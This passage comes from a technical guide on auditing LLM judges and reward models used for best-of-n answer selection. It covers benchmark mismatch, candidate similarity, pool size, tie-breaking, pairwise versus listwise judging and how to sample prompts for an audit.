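| Reversed logic | 13 | 0.91 |
| Exaggerated claim | 12 | 0.84 |
| Omission | 9 | 0.25 |

A judge's 90% accuracy on planted errors therefore does not predict how many natural errors it will catch. For three of the four flaws, the judges ranked in the same order on planted and natural errors, so a planted set may still show which judge is better at catching a specific kind of mistake. For omissions, the judges' scores were too close together to give a stable order.

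The replacement changed who wrote the flawed answers as well as the flaws. GPT-4o had written both answers in the original pairs, but in the new pairs it wrote the correct answer and Claude wrote the flawed one. Claude's errors may have been harder for the judges to detect, or the judges may have favored Claude's style. If style was the reason, differences in style made these pairs harder, whereas Zhou and colleagues suspect that such differences make RewardBench easier. Both effects are possible, because a difference in style helps a judge only when the judge favors the style of the better answer.

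### Why a harder set may not be a matched one

Researchers have long responded to easy test sets by building harder ones. Li and colleagues describe three examples. LLMBar (2024) tests whether a judge can tell an answer that follows the instructions from one that only looks attractive. RM-Bench (2025) makes subtle changes to the content of answers and varies their style. JudgeBench (2025) pairs right and wrong answers written by the same model to questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Even strong judges could score close to chance on it.

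Such sets are hard for different reasons, so they can rank different judges first. Li and colleagues tested the same judges on JudgeBench and on 139 of their own questions for which Gemini 2.5 Pro had made the two answers harder to tell apart. The table gives results for four of the judges. A pair counts as correct only if the judge was right with the answers in both orders.

| Judge | Hardened planted errors | JudgeBench |
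|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 51% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a small lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro on the planted errors, which could be chance, but trails it by 19 points on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B is 7 points ahead of GPT-4o on one set and 14 behind on the other. Li and colleagues attribute the change at the top of the ranking to JudgeBench's emphasis on reasoning, mathematics and coding. A developer who chose the set with the lower scores because a harder test seemed safer could easily pick the wrong judge.

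An adversarial set moves even further from ordinary use. JudgeBench-Pro adds material to JudgeBench that is designed to trigger judges' biases. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 47 points lower on it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 11 points lower. These results are useful if someone may try to manipulate the judge, but much less useful for predicting how well it will choose among a model's ordinary answers.

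Auditors sometimes collect hard pairs by keeping the ones that judges got wrong. This is circular if the same judges then take the test. Suppose judges A and B are each right about 80% of pairs and make their errors independently. At least one of them errs on 36% of pairs, and if the auditor keeps only those, each judge's accuracy on them is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{0.36} \approx 44\%$$

A third judge that is equally good but took no part in the selection still scores 80% if its errors are also independent, so the set makes it look far better than the judges that did. In practice, judges' errors overlap, which reduces the distortion but does not eliminate it.

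Li and colleagues guarded against this problem by repeating their analysis on the 139 questions, which they had chosen without reference to any judge's errors. On the subset chosen by judges' errors, Claude Haiku 4.5 detected omissions 11 points more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the independent questions, Sonnet was 3 points ahead, though this comparison used only 30 omissions. A developer who trusted the first result might have picked Haiku to review contracts for missing clauses.

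A set that is hard for some judges can also offer easier choices than the deployment. Landesberg scored pools of four answers from RewardBench 2 and from PPE's mathematics questions, apparently with the same judge. Recovery was 32% on PPE but 87% on RewardBench 2, which many reward models struggle with. The two sets differ in subject matter as well as candidates, so the gap can't be attributed to the source of the candidates alone. For judges used in training, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the outcome much less well than accuracy on examples from the training set did.

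### Measuring how similar the candidates are

The surest way to match the candidates is to take complete pools from the deployment's own logs. If the system stores only the winning answers, it has to start storing the rejected ones too, because the winning answers alone don't show how close the alternatives were or what the judge missed. If there are no logs yet, the developer can run the deployment's model on suitable prompts with the same instructions and sampling settings. A developer who takes candidates from elsewhere should check how closely they resemble the deployment's own.

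The most relevant comparison is how much the answers to one prompt differ in quality. With $m$ prompts, $n$ candidates each and the notation used earlier, the variance within prompts is

$$s^2_{\text{within}} = \frac{1}{m(n-1)} \sum_{x,i} (O_{xi} - \bar O_x)^2$$

Its square root, $s_{\text{within}}$, is in the same units as the labels, so it can be compared between two sets labelled in the same way. Random errors in the labels inflate it, especially where the true differences are small. The average gap between the best candidate and a random pick is also worth reporting, because it is the most a judge can add.

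The share of label variance that lies within prompts helped to explain Landesberg's global correlations, but it is a poor measure of how similar the candidates are because it also depends on how much the prompts differ from one another. Suppose the answers to each prompt have a standard deviation of 5 points in two sets, while the prompts' averages have a standard deviation of 10 points in the first set and 5 in the second. The within-prompt share is 20% in the first set and 50% in the second, although the candidates are equally close in both.

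Labels are expensive, so an auditor may have them for only a small part of the logs. But if the deployment uses a pointwise judge, judge scores are available for every logged pool. If the same judge with the same instructions ties 20% of pairs in the audit and 60% in the logs, the audit probably contains easier choices. The difference in tie rates isn't proof, because a judge may also give equally good answers different scores based on length or style.

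Simple features of the text help to detect that. The auditor can compare the ratio of the longest answer to the shortest, the use of headings and lists, and the share of words that two answers have in common. For answers $a$ and $b$ with sets of distinct words $W_a$ and $W_b$, that share is

$$\frac{|W_a \cap W_b|}{|W_a \cup W_b|}$$

Word overlap is useful for checking whether two sets of pools are alike, but not for deciding which pairs are close in quality. Two solutions to an equation can be identical except for a minus sign that makes one of them wrong, and two equally good poems may share hardly any words.

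A more telling check is to see how often a rule that ignores content picks the better answer. The shorter-answer rule on PPE's coding pairs is an example. An invented comparison between a borrowed set and a sample of deployment logs might look like this:

| Measure | Borrowed set | Deployment logs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of labels within prompts (out of 100) | 18 | 6 |
| Average gap between the best candidate and a random pick | 19 | 6 |
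| Judge's tie rate | 20% | 60% |
| Median ratio of longest to shortest answer | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| How often the longer of two answers is better | 70% | 52% |

The borrowed candidates differ three times as much in quality as those in deployment, and a judge that always prefers the longer answer would do well on them but barely beat chance in deployment. Keeping only the borrowed pools with a small spread of quality would fix the first problem, but length might still predict quality within those pools. Averages can also hide a mixture, such as nine pools of near-identical answers for every pool that contains a terrible one, so the auditor should compare the whole distribution of each measure across prompts.

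A set designed to compare judges may need more varied candidates than a deployment produces. For a test of best-of-16 selection, Malik and colleagues sampled a relatively weak model, because stronger models answered correctly so often that the choice of reward model made little difference. That suited their purpose, but a developer whose product runs on one of the stronger models would see a larger gain in such a test than any judge could deliver to users. The developer should draw new candidates from the product's own model and repeat the comparison whenever that model or its sampling settings change.

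## How many candidates to include and how to ask the judge

An audit can give the judge an easier task than it faces in deployment, even if the candidates come from the deployed model. In many test sets the judge compares two answers at a time, whereas in a best-of-16 system it has to pick the best of sixteen. The audit may also use different instructions, fewer judge calls or a different rule for ties. The number of candidates can matter because accuracy on pairs reliably predicts selection from larger pools only under some conditions.

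### From two candidates to many

In the normal model used earlier, pairwise accuracy is all an auditor needs. If a judge orders a share $p$ of random pairs correctly, its recovery at every pool size is

$$\text{recovery} = \sin\left(\pi\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

A judge with 80% pairwise accuracy would recover 81% of the possible gain whether it chose from 4 candidates or 32. Viola's results also support using pairwise accuracy, which predicted reward models' losses in best-of-32 selection better than the other measures did.

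The formula assumes that quality varies smoothly within the pool. Suppose instead that one answer is right, all the others are equally wrong, and the judge's score for each answer includes an independent, normally distributed error. The right answer then has to outscore the highest-scoring wrong one, whose score tends to rise as more wrong answers are added.

| Candidates | Random choice | Judge with 80% pairwise accuracy | Judge with 95% pairwise accuracy |
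|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| 4 | 25% | 61% | 88% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 45% | 80% |
| 16 | 6% | 32% | 70% |
| 32 | 3% | 22% | 60% |

The weaker judge's recovery falls from 60% with two candidates to 19% with 32. So at $n = 32$, the same pairwise accuracy of 80% can correspond to a recovery of 81% or 19%, depending on how quality is spread within the pool. Real deployments probably mix the two cases, because an easy prompt yields many good answers and a hard one only a few.

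### Answers that the judge overrates

A high score can come from high quality or from an error in the answer's favour. In the normal model, a share $\rho^2$ of the winner's lead over the average score reflects quality, and the rest is error. For the judge in Landesberg's main benchmark, with a within-prompt correlation of 0.27, error makes up 93% of the lead. Larger pools still improve such a judge's selections, because the winner's quality rises along with the error. They can make the selections worse if the judge occasionally makes very large errors, since a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer it badly overrates.

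A best-of-$k$ curve makes this visible. It plots the average quality of the judge's pick against the number of candidates, $k$. An auditor who has labelled $n$ candidates per prompt can calculate the curve for every $k$ up to $n$ without further judge calls. Sort a prompt's candidates from the lowest judge score to the highest, and let $O_{(i)}$ be the label of the $i$-th. That candidate wins a random subset of size $k$ if the other $k - 1$ members all come from the $i - 1$ candidates below it, so the expected quality of the pick is

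$$Q(k) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}\, O_{(i)}$$

Averaging $Q(k)$ over all prompts gives the curve. For the judge that swapped the top two candidates in the earlier pool (quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68), $Q(k)$ is 0.7425, 0.765, 0.75 and 0.70 for $k$ from 1 to 4. The judge does best with two candidates because a pair often leaves out the overrated 0.70 candidate.

One prompt can produce such a fall by chance, but if the average over many prompts falls, the judge is giving its very highest scores to worse answers than those it scores fairly high. A perfect judge's curve never falls, and a judge that picks at random has a flat curve. If a curve rises and then levels off, candidates added beyond that point cost money without improving the result.

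The next table is for the earlier judge that orders ordinary answers perfectly but rates the terrible 1% above them all. The quality of ordinary answers follows a standard normal distribution, and the terrible ones have a quality of −3.

| Candidates | Average quality of the pick |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.03 |
| 4 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 1.08 |
| 16 | 1.06 |
| 32 | 0.68 |
| 64 | −0.19 |

An audit with four candidates would show a large gain, but with 64 candidates users would be better off with a single random answer. The audit can't reveal this because the formula for $Q(k)$ can't extrapolate beyond the labelled pool.

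### How far selection moves the output

Best-of-$n$ selection changes which answers users see, and researchers often measure the size of that change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The divergence is zero if the selected answers have the same distribution as the model's ordinary ones, and it grows as the two distributions move apart. A common formula for it is

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

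To derive it, let $v$ be the share of the model's answers that score lower than a given answer. For an ordinary answer, $v$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1. The selected answer has the highest $v$ of $n$ independent draws, which gives a density of $n v^{n-1}$. The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two densities:

$$\int_0^1 n v^{n-1} \log\left(n v^{n-1}\right) dv = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

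This calculation assumes continuous scores, with no repeated answers and no ties. In general the formula is only an upper bound, as *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves, and the true divergence can be much smaller. For example, if a model has only two possible answers, each with probability one half, the divergence is at most $\log 2 = 0.69$ even if the judge always finds the preferred one, but the formula gives 2.50 for $n = 32$.

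| Candidates | Upper bound on the divergence | Chance that the pick is among the judge's top 5% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 19% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 56% |
| 32 | 2.50 | 81% |

The divergence does not measure improvement, because a judge whose scores are unrelated to quality can move the output as far as a perfect one. The last column is more useful to an auditor because it indicates which answers the judge has to assess correctly. With 32 candidates, the winner usually comes from the small group of answers that the judge rates highest. Only one random pair in 400 consists of two such answers, so an audit of random pairs hardly tests the comparisons that decide the winner.

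### Tests with larger pools

In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested judges on the work of research agents, which search for sources and write long reports. An LLM inserted one flaw into the record of an agent's steps or into its final report, for example by swapping two citation numbers. Two people checked each of the 472 pairs of original and flawed versions. The judge scored the two versions separately and succeeded only if the original scored higher. The best judge for each kind of flaw succeeded on 45.7% of pairs with reasoning flaws, 54.5% with tool-use flaws and 47.5% with report flaws.

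Accuracy dropped when the original had to outscore four to seven flawed versions at once. Some drop was certain, because beating all of them is harder than beating any one. More informatively, the drop was largest for the records of agents' steps, which are long and hard to compare, and smaller for the reports.

These figures count ties as failures, so a result below 50% isn't necessarily worse than guessing. Qwen3-32B failed on all 140 reasoning pairs, presumably because it gave both versions the same score nearly every time. A system that broke those ties at random would pick the original about half the time.

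The better judge of pairs is not always the better selector, as Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) show in *You Only Judge Once*. They trained two versions of reward models for questions about images and videos. One scored each answer alone, and the other read all the answers together before scoring them. The table gives the accuracy of the two versions built on Qwen3-VL-4B.

| Test | Scored alone | Scored together |
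|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench (pairs) | 67.4% | 63.6% |
| Multimodal RewardBench (pairs) | 73.5% | 71.2% |
| MM-RLHF RewardBench (pairs) | 88.8% | 84.7% |
| VideoRewardBench (pairs) | 58.1% | 64.9% |
| Best of 4, images | 49.6% | 58.8% |
| Best of 4, videos | 40.6% | 47.5% |

The version that scored each answer separately won three of the four pairwise tests but lost both best-of-4 tests. A developer who chose by pairwise accuracy could have picked the version that was worse at selecting from four answers. However, the tests also differ in their questions, and the two versions had different training objectives. With another base model, Molmo2-4B, scoring answers together was better on all six tests. A cleaner comparison would draw the pairs and the larger pools from the same answers.

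### Preference graphs

A third design keeps every reliable comparison within a pool. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) collected 842 instructions for *IF-RewardBench*, each with several constraints, such as a length limit and a required format. For each instruction, one of 16 models wrote eight answers, and people or programs checked every answer against every constraint. One answer counts as better than another only if it meets all the constraints that the other meets and at least one more.

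Suppose answer A meets three constraints, B meets only the first two and C only the third. A is better than both B and C, but B and C are unranked because each meets a constraint that the other misses. A preference graph has an arrow from each answer to every answer that is better than it. After further checks, the average graph had about seven answers and eleven arrows, linking roughly half of all possible pairs.

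Judges then ranked the answers. Gemini 3 Pro's rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.609 with the graphs, compared with 0.755 for people who had not taken part in the labelling. Wen and colleagues argue that this listwise evaluation is more realistic than asking for a single winner, because many training methods use the scores of all the answers. That is a good argument for judges used in training, but best-of-$n$ selection uses only the top answer.

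IF-RewardBench has more relevant evidence about selection, from a test in which 15 judges picked the best of eight answers to each of 300 new instructions from a chat platform. Judges' results on the benchmark predicted the quality of these picks much better than their results on earlier instruction-following benchmarks did. But the best-of-8 test used the same 16 models and the same labelling procedure as the benchmark. The result therefore supports matching an audit to the judge's use, but it doesn't show that the ranking format made the predictions better.

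### How coarse scores create ties

A judge offered more possible scores may not use them. The judge in Landesberg's main benchmark could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values.

A judge's written score also leaves out part of its assessment. Before an LLM writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible one. Suppose it gives answer A a 7 with probability 60% and an 8 with 40%, and answer B a 7 with 60% and a 6 with 40%. The most probable score is 7 for both, so the answers tie, but A wins on the probability-weighted average, by 7.4 to 6.6.

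*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* compares these two ways of reading a score. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, method and test material. The table shows results for pointwise judging of RewardBench pairs on a nine-point scale, with ties counting half.

| Judge | Ties with the most probable score | Accuracy of the average on those ties | Accuracy with the most probable score | Accuracy with the average |
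|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17% | 72% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 69% | 72.2% | 79.3% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from breaking ties. GPT-4o's scores tied on 17% of pairs, and accuracy on those pairs rose from the 50% expected of a coin toss to 72%. This adds $0.17 \times 0.22 = 3.7$ percentage points, out of a total gain of 4.0. A finer scale did not reduce ties. With 99 possible scores, GPT-4o's most probable scores tied slightly more often, on 20% of pairs, and accuracy fell to 81.7%.

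Asking these judges to explain their reasoning before scoring made the probabilities more concentrated and the average less useful. Llama's accuracy with the average fell from 79.3% to 72.7%. Reasoning doesn't always hurt, though. When Wen and colleagues switched off the reasoning mode of a newer model, GLM-4.6, its correlation with the preference graphs fell from 0.42 to 0.28.

If a commercial model returns only text, without probabilities, a developer can ask for several scores and average them. On 500 prompts, Landesberg found that averaging five scores per answer cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but raised the share of correct picks only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so it broke many ties without finding the better answer. Rescoring only the top two candidates, and only when their scores were close, gave almost the same accuracy with 7.7 calls per prompt instead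 of 20.

### Pairwise against pointwise judging

A pairwise judge can avoid ties by naming a winner directly. Landesberg compared pointwise and pairwise judging on 7,000 pairs and found that pairwise judging cut the tie rate from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery in best-of-2 selection from 21.1% to 61.2%. In 3,662 pairs, the pointwise scores tied although the reference labels differed. The pairwise judge named a winner in nearly all of these and was right 78.5% of the time. About 500 of the 7,000 pairs included the deliberately unhelpful answer, which raises both recovery figures but can't explain the difference between them.

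The advantage disappeared in a stricter test with four candidates, in which the judge compared all six possible pairs for each prompt.

| Judge | Prompts | Pointwise recovery | Pairwise recovery | Tokens used by pairwise judging, relative to pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 2.4 times |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 2.1 times |

These samples are too small to show that pairwise judging is worse. Scaling the interval from Landesberg's main benchmark, as for the earlier pilot, gives about ±16 points for 100 prompts and ±25 points for 40. The comparison is somewhat more precise than these intervals imply, by an unknown amount, because both methods used the same prompts. The test shows that a large gain on pairs need not carry over to a larger pool.

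Ties or position bias could explain the contrast. Six comparisons among four candidates often leave two or three with the same number of wins. If the verdicts were random, half of all pools would have a tie for first place. The judge also saw each pair in only one order, so any preference for the first or second answer would not cancel out.

The uncertainty about which model judged the main benchmark also affects how to interpret the best-of-2 gain. If GPT-4.1 nano produced the pointwise scores and GPT-5 the pairwise verdicts, much of the gain would come from using a stronger judge. That would also explain why the gain vanished in the stricter test, for which Landesberg apparently reran both methods with a single model.

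A larger experiment on images suggests that presentation order matters. In *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-VL-8B choose among eight generated images for each of 256 prompts. They measured quality with HPSv2.1, a model trained to predict which images people prefer. In a second test, with nine images per prompt, they used human ratings.

| Method | Judge calls for eight images | Recovery, HPSv2.1 | Recovery, human ratings |
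|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 8 | 43.1% | 31.0% |
| Listwise, one order | 1 | 47.5% | 27.6% |
| Listwise, averaged over eight orders | 8 | 58.0% | 33.8% |
| Pairwise, one order | 28 | 47.7% | 30.7% |
| Pairwise, both orders, counting verdicts | 56 | 56.1% | 35.1% |
| Swap-Pair | 56 | 64.2% | 38.0% |

Pairwise judging in one order was barely better than pointwise judging by the first measure and no better by the second. Asking in both orders helped by both measures. Swap-Pair, which Chang and colleagues propose, also uses the judge's probabilities. It adds up how strongly the judge prefers an image in the two orders, so a weak preference in one order and a strong opposite preference in the other no longer count as a tie.

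The experiment used images, so the gains may differ in size for text. But with the same judge and candidates, procedures called "pairwise" differed by up to 16 points in recovery, so an audit of one is a poor guide to how another will perform.

### When a worse candidate changes the winner

If a judge prefers A to B, adding a candidate that is worse than both should not make it choose B. A pointwise judge meets this condition automatically because it scores each candidate separately, but a listwise judge may not.

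Chang and colleagues tested this on five open multimodal judges. Each judge saw the three images that people had ranked highest for a prompt and a fourth image that the judge considered worse than the top two. The researchers tried up to fifty different fourth images for each prompt. The winner changed with the choice of fourth image for 34–46% of prompts, depending on the judge. To measure ordinary noise, they repeated the test with fifty nearly identical copies of one worse image, and the winner changed for 9–18% of prompts. For each judge, the difference between the two rates was 22 to 31 percentage points.

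A change in the winner is much easier to find in fifty attempts than in the single judgment a deployment normally makes of each pool. Adding a single worse image changed the winner about as often as adding a nearly identical copy or a plain grey square. The effect is therefore most serious when someone can choose the added candidate to manipulate the result. Candidate order is a more immediate problem, because shuffling eight images changed the listwise judge's pick in 62.5% of pools.

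Adding a candidate can change which of the others a system picks, even though the pairwise verdicts between them stay the same. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so each has one win, and the system breaks the tie in favour of A. If D joins them, beating A but losing to B and C, then B and C have two wins each and A still has one. So adding D makes A lose, even though D lost most of its own comparisons. Swap-Pair prevents this by first removing any candidate that loses to a rival that also beats everything the candidate beats. Here it removes D, because C beats both D and A, the only candidate D beats.

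These results mean that an auditor of a listwise judge cannot drop the obviously bad candidates to save labels, or calculate a best-of-$k$ curve from one ranking of the full pool, because the judge might choose differently from a smaller pool. A useful extra check is to hide a known best candidate in the list. *Looks Right, Works Right* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) did this by adding the original app design to the copies that judges ranked. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed the original first almost every time. GPT-5.1 often ranked it last, on the grounds that it was not an independent candidate. This check belongs in a separate run because the hidden candidate changes the pool.

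### Copying the deployed procedure

Pairwise accuracy is reasonable for narrowing down a long list of judges, but the final audit should test the whole selection procedure as users will experience it. That includes the number of candidates, the judge's instructions, the order of presentation, the number of calls and the rule for ties.

The instructions can matter as much as the choice of judge. In REFLECT, Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 23.2% of the flaws in reports when it gave passages a single overall score, and 56.9% when it scored them on several listed criteria. An audit that used better instructions than the deployed ones would overstate how well the judge performs in use.

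Auditors can easily overlook how the deployed system breaks ties. Suppose it keeps the first candidate when scores tie, and the first candidate is always the greedy answer, which Zhou and colleagues found to be better on average than a random sample. If the judge often gives several candidates the top score, an audit that breaks ties at random will underestimate the quality that users receive. If the deployed system breaks ties at random, the auditor can remove a source of noise by averaging the labels of the tied candidates instead of drawing one.

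If the developer hasn't chosen a pool size, the audit should use the largest one under consideration. With a pointwise judge, the best-of-$k$ curve then covers all the smaller sizes. Labelling 32 candidates for each of 200 prompts takes 6,400 labels, which may be too many. Labelling only the judge's pick and one random candidate per prompt takes at most 400 labels and still estimates how much selection improves on a random draw. It can't measure recovery, because the quality of the best candidate remains unknown.

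## Which prompts to include

A judge can improve the result only on prompts whose candidate responses differ in quality. An auditor therefore has a reason to drop prompts that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, and label others instead. But users send the dropped prompts too, so an audit without them can't measure how much the judge improves the product as a whole.

### Prompts on which the judge can make a difference

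When Frick and colleagues built PPE, which has 32 answers to each prompt, they removed every prompt on which all the answers were right or all were wrong. With a few exceptions, they also removed prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were right. Prompts above the upper limit seemed too easy. Below the lower limit, a right answer may be a lucky guess, such as the correct letter in a multiple-choice question after nonsensical reasoning.

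The filter concentrates the test on prompts that can separate good judges from bad ones. But the resulting test doesn't show how common such prompts are, and it leaves out some on which a judge could help most. The lower limit excludes prompts with one to three right answers out of 32. A random pick from these is right 3–9% of the time and a perfect judge is always right, so the possible gain is 91–97 percentage points. For prompts with 29 to 31 right answers, the possible gain is only 3–9 points. Finding a rare right answer to a hard problem may be the main reason to draw 32 answers, and developers with that aim should keep the hard prompts and check the reasoning behind right answers for lucky guesses.

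### From mixed prompts to all traffic

Suppose a deployment receives 1,000 prompts. On 600 of them all the candidates are right, on 150 all are wrong, and on 250 some are right and some are wrong. On those 250 mixed prompts, a random pick is right 45% of the time and the judge's pick is right 70% of the time.

| How the answer is chosen | Right on the 250 mixed prompts | Right on all 1,000 prompts |
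|---|---|---|
| At random | 45% | 71.25% |
| By the judge | 70% | 77.5% |
| Perfectly | 100% | 85% |

The judge adds 25 points on the mixed prompts, but only $0.25 \times 25 = 6.25$ points over all traffic. A developer who expected 25 would overestimate the benefit fourfold.

Recovery is 45% in both columns, because prompts without differences add nothing to the judge's gain or the possible gain. Top-1 accuracy rises from 70% to 92.5% when the auditor includes all prompts, because any pick counts as the best on 750 of them.

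Within-prompt correlation falls instead when the 750 prompts are included. All answers to any one of these prompts have the same label, so the prompts add nothing to the numerator of the formula. But a judge often gives equally good answers slightly different scores, which increases the denominator. If its scores vary as much on these prompts as on the others, including the 750 makes the sum of squared score deviations four times as large and halves the correlation, for instance from 0.40 to 0.20, even though the judge's picks are no worse.

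The share of mixed prompts also depends on the pool size. If each answer to a prompt is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of a mixed pool is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

For $p = 0.9$, the chance that a prompt is mixed is 34% with four candidates and 81% with sixteen. The auditor should therefore count mixed prompts using pools of the same size as those in deployment.

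### How the prompt mix moves the headline figure

Landesberg repeated the main analysis on 512 mathematics prompts from PPE, and the measures disagreed about which material suited the judge better.

| Measure | Main benchmark | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Share of label variance between prompts | 81% | 30% |
| Global correlation | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Recovery | 21% | 30% |

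Global correlation is lower on mathematics, although the judge selects somewhat better there. It gets less help from differences between prompts.

PPE's filter probably accounts for part of this contrast. When labels are only right (1) or wrong (0), and $p_x$ is the share of right answers to prompt $x$, Landesberg splits their variance as follows:

$$\mathrm{Var}(O) = \mathrm{Var}(p_x) + \mathbb{E}[p_x(1-p_x)]$$

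The first term is the variance between prompts, and the second is the variance within them. In the example of 1,000 prompts, suppose every mixed prompt has 45% right answers. The total variance is then 0.205. Of this, 0.062 is within prompts, so 70% is between them. Dropping the other 750 prompts reduces the between-prompt share to zero. PPE's limits are less strict, but if every $p_x$ lies between 0.1 and 0.9, the share cannot exceed 64%. A set filtered to that range could not have matched the main benchmark's 81%, whatever its subject. Unfiltered mathematics questions might show a much larger gap between the two correlations.

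Plain accuracy also depends on the mix of clear and ambiguous cases. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges with a basic prompt were right 96.6% of the time on a true-or-false accuracy task, but only 61.8% of the time on its ambiguous cases. The error counts imply that these cases made up roughly 8% of the judgments and 88% of the errors. If half the cases were ambiguous, the same judges would score about 81%.

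### Random and stratified samples

The simplest way to get the right mix is to draw prompts at random from the deployment's logs. Each kind of request then appears in roughly its true proportion, so plain averages need no correction. The drawback is that the sample contains few rare requests. If 5% of prompts are medical, a random sample of 400 contains only about 20 medical prompts.

A stratified sample divides the logs into groups, or strata, and takes a chosen number of prompts at random from each. This lets the auditor oversample rare or high-stakes cases. To restore the true mix, the auditor weights each prompt by $1/\pi_x$, where $\pi_x$ is its probability of being included. This is equivalent to averaging within each stratum and weighting the averages by the strata's shares of traffic. The strata don't have to be accurate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) groups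 answers by a model's stated confidence and points out that the random sampling and the weights make the estimate valid even if the confidence is inaccurate. An auditor can likewise sort prompts with an imperfect topic classifier, whose mistakes make the strata less useful but don't bias the overall result.

Suppose the judge adds 4 points of quality on ordinary requests, where a perfect judge would add 8. On medical requests, which are 5% of traffic, it loses 4 points where a perfect judge would add 20. Over all traffic, the judge gains $0.95 \times 4 - 0.05 \times 4 = 3.6$ points out of a possible $0.95 \times 8 + 0.05 \times 20 = 8.6$, a recovery of 42%. An auditor who took 200 prompts from each group and didn't weight them by traffic share would report a recovery of zero. Weighting the two groups' recoveries, 50% and −20%, is also wrong and gives 46.5%. Because recovery is a ratio, the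 auditor has to weight the gain and the possible gain separately, then divide the first by the second.

The next table compares the two designs, assuming that the gain's standard deviation across prompts is 20 points in both groups.

| Sample of 400 prompts | Medical prompts | Gain over all traffic (95% interval) | Gain on medical prompts (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 20 | 3.6 ± 2.0 | −4 ± 8.8 |
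| Stratified | 200 | 3.6 ± 2.6 | −4 ± 2.8 |

From the random sample, the auditor could not tell whether the judge helped or hurt on medical questions. The stratified sample shows that it hurt, though the overall figure is slightly less precise.

Saving labels is a weaker reason to stratify. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) considers studies in which an LLM rates every item and people rate a sample. The best plan assigns more human ratings to the strata where the LLM predicts them poorly. In one example with two equally large strata, the LLM's ratings explain 80% of the variance in human ratings in the first and 30% in the second. The best plan needs 33 human ratings in the first and 61 in the second, or 94 in all, while a poorly balanced plan with adequate precision needs 195. But compared with sampling both strata at the same rate, the best plan saves at most 12.9%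 of the human ratings in Kim's comparisons, and barely 2% when the strata differ moderately.

Labelling the prompts on which the judge seems least certain can make the estimate less precise. Landesberg prioritized prompts on which the judge's top two scores were close. The variance of the estimate was 20% higher than with random choice when a quarter of the prompts had labels, and twice as high when half did. An ideal choice would have cut the variance by 45% and 77% respectively, but finding the ideal prompts requires the labels that the auditor is trying to avoid collecting.

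### Subjects and languages

Judges' strengths differ by subject, so which judge scores highest in an audit can depend on the subjects it covers. The table gives accuracy on PPE's pairs of right and wrong answers for three of the judges that Frick and colleagues tested in 2024.

| Judge | General knowledge | Mathematics | Science | Coding | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
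| Athene-RM-70B | 77% | 79% | 59% | 68% | 62% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81% | 86% | 63% | 54% | 58% | 68% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 62% | 68% | 55% | 74% | 62% | 64% |

The small reward model in the last row has the lowest average but is the best of the three on code. For a product whose traffic is 80% coding and 20% mathematics, the reward model's expected accuracy would be 73%, compared with 60% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A developer can do this calculation with any public benchmark that reports results by subject. It corrects for the mix of subjects, but not for any differences in the candidates or in the prompts within a subject.

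Judges' weaknesses can also span subjects. Li and colleagues found that the two judges best at noticing omitted qualifications were among the three least accurate overall on their independent set of 139 questions. An auditor of a service that summarizes contracts or drug labels should therefore include enough prompts where omissions matter.

Language is another possible stratum. PPE also has 16,038 Chatbot Arena pairs with human votes, covering more than 121 languages, with 55% of the pairs in English.

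| Judge | English (8,842 pairs) | Chinese (1,823) | Korean (338) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 65.4% | 66.7% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 65.5% | 66.4% | 71.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9% | 57.2% | 68.8% |

Skywork's accuracy is almost 6 points lower in Chinese than in English. On all the non-English pairs together it is only about 1 point lower, so a single "other languages" group would hide the drop in Chinese. The Korean figures look better, but they have a margin of error of at least 5 points because the sample is small and the accuracy figures leave out ties. A random sample of this traffic has too few pairs in the less common languages to measure accuracy in them precisely.

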